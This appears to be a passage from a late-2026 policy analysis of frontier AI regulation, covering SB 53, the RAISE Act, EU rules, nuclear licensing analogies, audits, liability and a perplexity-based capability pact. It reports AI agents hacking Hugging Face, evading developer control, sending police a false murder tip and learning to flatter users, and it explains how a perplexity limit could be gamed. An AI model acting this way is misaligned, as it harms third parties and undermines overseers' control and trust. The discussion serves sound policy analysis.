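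In the earlier example of time inconsistency, the delay needed to keep a promise cost a company $400 million. A $1 million fine is 0.25% of that, so it would hardly affect the decision unless a court counted many separate violations. If the company had a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum European fine would be $600 million, but this would deter the company only if the chance of paying it in full were above two-thirds.

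### Weakening a threshold and still complying

Suppose a company's framework requires stronger safeguards once a model raises novices' success in a weapons-planning exercise by 20 percentage points. The company's new model raises success by 30 points. On March 1, the company changes the threshold to 40 and publishes the revised framework with a two-page justification. On March 10, it releases the model with its existing safeguards.

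The company has probably complied with SB 53, because it has a framework, followed the version in force and published the change on time. It must summarize its risk assessment when it releases the model, so readers may work out what happened. But SB 53 does not give the Attorney General power to reject a justification for being weak. The company would have broken the law if it had released the model before changing the figure, or if it had knowingly misled the public about the risk. The same would be true in New York from January.

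The European rules give the company less freedom. The AI Office would see the change and the reasons for it within days, and it could argue that a 30-point increase is an unacceptable risk without stronger safeguards. The Commission can demand information or access to the model, and can order a recall. The Code also requires the framework to be at least "state of the art", but that standard depends partly on what other companies do, so it can drift with the industry. If most rivals already used 40 points, the company could argue that it had only caught up with normal practice.

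SB 53 also binds a company only to the framework it publishes under the law, which may not be its main safety policy. Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 in December 2025 and described its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. It removed the pause commitment from the Responsible Scaling Policy eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, but this may not have changed its legal framework. An evaluator should therefore compare successive versions of both documents.

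### Enforcement and OpenAI's request

In February 2026, a watchdog group called the Midas Project made the first public accusation under SB 53. It claimed that OpenAI had broken its own safety commitments by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model OpenAI rated High for cybersecurity (Fortune, 2026). The group could not take the claim to court because only the Attorney General can sue under SB 53.

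The July break-in at Hugging Face exposed a larger gap in SB 53. The law requires companies to report "critical safety incidents", but most of the definition depends on death, injury or catastrophic harm. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the break-in fell outside the law's disclosure and enforcement rules, and that OpenAI revealed it voluntarily.

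Constantin adds that on August 21, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models that companies are still training or testing. Developers would have to monitor these models for signs of a serious incident and strengthen their cybersecurity throughout development. A year earlier, OpenAI (2025) had asked the state to treat companies as compliant if they signed the EU Code or a safety agreement with a federal agency.

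The new request would close part of the gap, but it wouldn't fix any threshold. OpenAI also defined serious incidents narrowly, as conduct that could get past another organization's security and expose its confidential information. That definition would exclude the intrusion by OpenAI's agents into the company's own research systems. It would probably also exclude the incidents at Anthropic described in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* (Kahn, 2026), where an agent started US visa applications and sent police a false tip about a murder. Anthropic told the governments involved only months later. The White House then ordered leading AI companies to disclose such incidents immediately.

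California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in August into the Hugging Face break-in and served OpenAI with a subpoena on September 29 (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On November 16, he announced a lawsuit accusing OpenAI of inadequate safeguards and of obstructing the investigation (Johnson, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*, 2026).

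The title page of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws, not SB 53. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and failed to follow its own internal policies. It also says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. These are one side's allegations, but they show that older laws can be used against a company whose practice falls short of its public statements. Like SB 53, these laws do little about a company that openly lowers its standard and then meets it.

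### How a nuclear plant changes its limits

Every US nuclear plant's license fixes its safety limits in technical specifications, such as the maximum pressure in the cooling system and the number of backup pumps that must be working while the reactor runs. The operator can't change any of them, even to make them stricter, unless the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) approves a license amendment. The application must include a safety analysis. The NRC normally gives the public 30 days to comment, and people with a stake in the change can request a hearing.

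The operator can make many other changes to equipment and procedures alone. The regulation that separates the two is 10 CFR 50.59. In the version the NRC adopted in 1999, an operator must ask for approval if a change would do any of the following:

- cause more than a minimal increase in the frequency or the consequences of an accident already analyzed
- cause more than a minimal increase in the likelihood or the consequences of an equipment malfunction
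- make possible a new type of accident, or a malfunction with a new kind of result
- exceed or alter a design limit for one of the barriers that contain radioactive material
- depart from the calculation method behind the plant's safety analysis

The operator keeps a written record of its reasoning and sends the NRC a summary of its changes at least every two years.

NEI 96-07, industry guidance that the NRC has endorsed, counts an increase in the consequences of an accident as "minimal" if it uses up at most 10% of the margin between the current calculated radiation dose and the regulatory limit. Suppose the calculated dose is 10 rem and the limit is 25. The operator may add 1.5 rem without approval, which leaves a margin of 13.5, so the next change may add 1.35. After 20 such changes, the dose would be 25 − 15 × 0.9²⁰, or about 23 rem.

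The operator would have used 88% of its original margin without filing a single application, because the baseline moves with every change. But it could never exceed 25 rem. The AI company's assurance standard in the earlier example, which fell from 90 to 72 in 20 releases, had no such limit.

An AI regulator could use the same division. Only the regulator could change capability thresholds, required safeguards and the response to a missing safeguard. The company could replace tests and filters on its own unless the new version would allow the release of a model that the old one would have blocked. The nuclear rule about calculation methods is especially worth copying because it covers cases where a company keeps a threshold's wording but makes the test for it easier.

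Much of the rest would not carry over. Nuclear engineers have a list of analyzed accidents and accepted ways to calculate how often they happen and how much radiation they release. AI companies have neither for catastrophic misuse. A more capable model may always make a new type of accident possible, so a literal copy of the rule would send nearly every major release to the regulator. License amendments can take a year, whereas Anthropic issued five versions of its policy in six months. The NRC also stations inspectors at every operating plant and can shut a plant down, because nobody may run a reactor without a license. None of the AI laws above creates a comparable license or puts inspectors inside a company.

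### Independent audits

An auditor can check whether a company follows its current policy or whether the company's protection has fallen since a fixed baseline. A compliance audit can miss drift completely. In the earlier example of a company that put release speed ahead of assurance, the requirement fell by 10 points, but a compliance audit would have passed every release because each one met the standard in force at the time.

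SB 53 and the RAISE Act do not require audits. Companies must describe how they use third parties and report how much outside evaluators took part in assessing a model, which could be very little. The EU Code does call for independent outside evaluation, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company can't find a qualified evaluator. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) conclude that California needs to strengthen its system of evaluation and assessment.

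Audits may be more accurate when the company being audited doesn't choose or pay the auditor. In Gujarat, India, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes an experiment in which some factories were instead assigned auditors at random. A central fund paid these auditors a fixed fee, and other inspectors repeated some of their measurements. The assigned auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the standard, and the factories cut their pollution. Because the experiment changed several things at once, it doesn't show how much of the effect came from changing who paid the auditors.

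AI would be harder to audit than pollution, which has an agreed unit and which a second inspector can measure again. But the payment rule is easy to copy. New York will charge large developers for the cost of running its new office, and a similar levy could pay auditors whom the developers do not choose.

Auditors also need evidence that companies mostly control. METR had private access at Anthropic, but Anthropic redacted much of the evidence from the public version of the review. Even a subpoena may not be enough. California alleges that OpenAI answered one with blog posts, other public information, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. A company's records can also be incomplete. OpenAI says it learned of the Hugging Face attack days later, from Hugging Face, so an auditor relying on OpenAI's incident list that week would not have found the attack. Auditors therefore need access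 to the raw logs and permission to run their own tests.

### Strict liability

Under strict liability, whoever causes harm pays for it, even if they took every reasonable precaution. Kahn gives the example of a tiger's owner, who in many places is responsible for any injuries the tiger causes. Applied to AI, this rule would make weak protection more expensive but let the company decide how much to spend on protection. It would not set a safety threshold or require disclosure.

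Suppose a safeguard costs $50 million and lowers the chance of a $10 billion disaster from 1% to 0.2%. It prevents $80 million of expected damage, so a company that would have to pay for all the damage should buy it. But a company worth only $3 billion can't lose more than that, so the safeguard saves it only $24 million in expected payments, and it is better off not buying it. Compulsory insurance could partly solve this, but insurers have no record of AI catastrophes to base premiums on.

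Kahn lists three possible drawbacks of strict liability: it might not work, it could curtail open-source AI, and it might push AI companies into their customers' markets. Open-source AI could suffer because a developer that publishes a model's weights can't monitor or withdraw the model but might still have to pay for what others do with it. AI companies could move into their customers' markets because a company that is liable for its customers' products anyway may prefer to sell those products itself and keep the profit.

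The main weakness of liability as a check on threshold drift is timing. A company that loosens a safeguard may go years without an accident, so it would pay no damages while it comes to see the looser rule as safe. Courts also have to trace the harm to a particular model, which is difficult if an attacker used several. Liability would work better for frequent, visible harms than for the rare ones that most capability thresholds address.

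### An agreement to limit capabilities

Companies could also agree to bind each other, which would address the argument that none of them can keep a strict standard alone. On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. A company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring ability by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text.

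To calculate perplexity, researchers give a model a text and record the probability it assigned to each word that actually came next. With n words and probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the formula is

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)/n)

A model that gives every correct word a probability of 1 in 10 has a perplexity of 10. Better models have lower perplexity. Measuring it takes little compute, gives a single number, and works early in training, before anyone has built tests for a model's particular skills. These are advantages for an agreement between rivals who distrust each other's evaluations.

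Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

The first objection fits earlier evidence. *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (Shlegeris et al., 2022) found that even a small version of GPT-3 predicted text better than people, although it was far worse than people at most work. Human perplexity therefore can't serve as the limit, and the companies would have to choose a number some other way.

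A developer could easily game the limit. Suppose models must score at least 5.0 and one scores 4.8. If its developer reduces the probability of every correct word by 6% and spreads the difference over thousands of other words, the score rises to 4.8/0.94, or about 5.1. The model would then meet the limit but remain almost as capable as before, because its first choice of word would rarely change.

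Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at hacking without improving its predictions of ordinary text. A company at the agreement's limit would naturally spend its computing on reinforcement learning. GPT-4o learned to flatter its users in this kind of training. The agreement could then slow the gains that come from better text prediction and speed up those from reinforcement learning, which is harder to control.

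Even with a better measure, someone would have to decide whether safeguards are adequate. If each company judges its own, the limit becomes another threshold that the company sets for itself. If they judge each other, each has a reason to be lenient, because it will soon need the others' approval. An outside body would therefore have to confirm the safeguards. The companies would also need to compare each proposed limit with the first one, because small reductions add up. If every new limit allowed perplexity to fall by 10%, seven steps would take it from 5.0 to 2.4. US antitrust law may restrict what competitors can agree, so the companies might need the government's support.

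OpenAI's plan was still a proposal in early December. Kaplan's reply is mildly encouraging because Anthropic disclosed figures that would let others begin to compare the two companies.

### The case against outside rules

Numbers in laws go out of date. SB 53 and the RAISE Act define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but Kaplan wrote that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less. If Anthropic counts computation the way the laws do, those models fall outside the definition, and SB 53 does not require transparency reports for them. The EU's computation threshold is ten times lower. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027, but the legislature would have to adopt them.

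Regulators can also act too early. Singer and colleagues note that a premature rule may entrench an ineffective policy, while a late one leaves people exposed. To get around this, the Code's drafters asked in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu for emergency updates that could take effect immediately in rare cases. The problem is worst for rules that set specific levels and tests, which go out of date faster than rules about who must approve a change or how soon the company must explain it.

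SB 53 may also lead companies to make their public frameworks less demanding than their actual practice. The law penalizes a company for breaking its own framework, so a precise promise carries more legal risk than a vague one. A company that promises to test every 90 days breaks its framework if it tests three days late, while a company that promises to test "as appropriate" has no fixed deadline to miss. New York's requirement to describe thresholds in detail helps a little, but a company can still describe an easy standard in detail.

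Political pressure can loosen a legal threshold just as commercial pressure can loosen a company's own. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that technology industry lobbying weakened SB 53 before it passed. Andrews describes similar pressure on New York's RAISE Act. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, legislators cut the act's maximum penalties by 90%, from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. They made the cut before the law took effect, so it cannot have been a response to experience with enforcement.

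The remaining laws face challenges too. In December 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Elon Musk's SpaceXAI is suing California over a different law, on disclosing training data, claiming that the law violates free speech. Legal experts quoted in Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* worry that an appeals court ruling could undo disclosure laws in general.

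Nuclear limits can also change. In May 2025, President Trump ordered the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale and reconsider the model of radiation risk behind its dose limits. A government that wants more reactors can change limits that plant operators can't, but it has to do so in public, where opponents can comment and sue.
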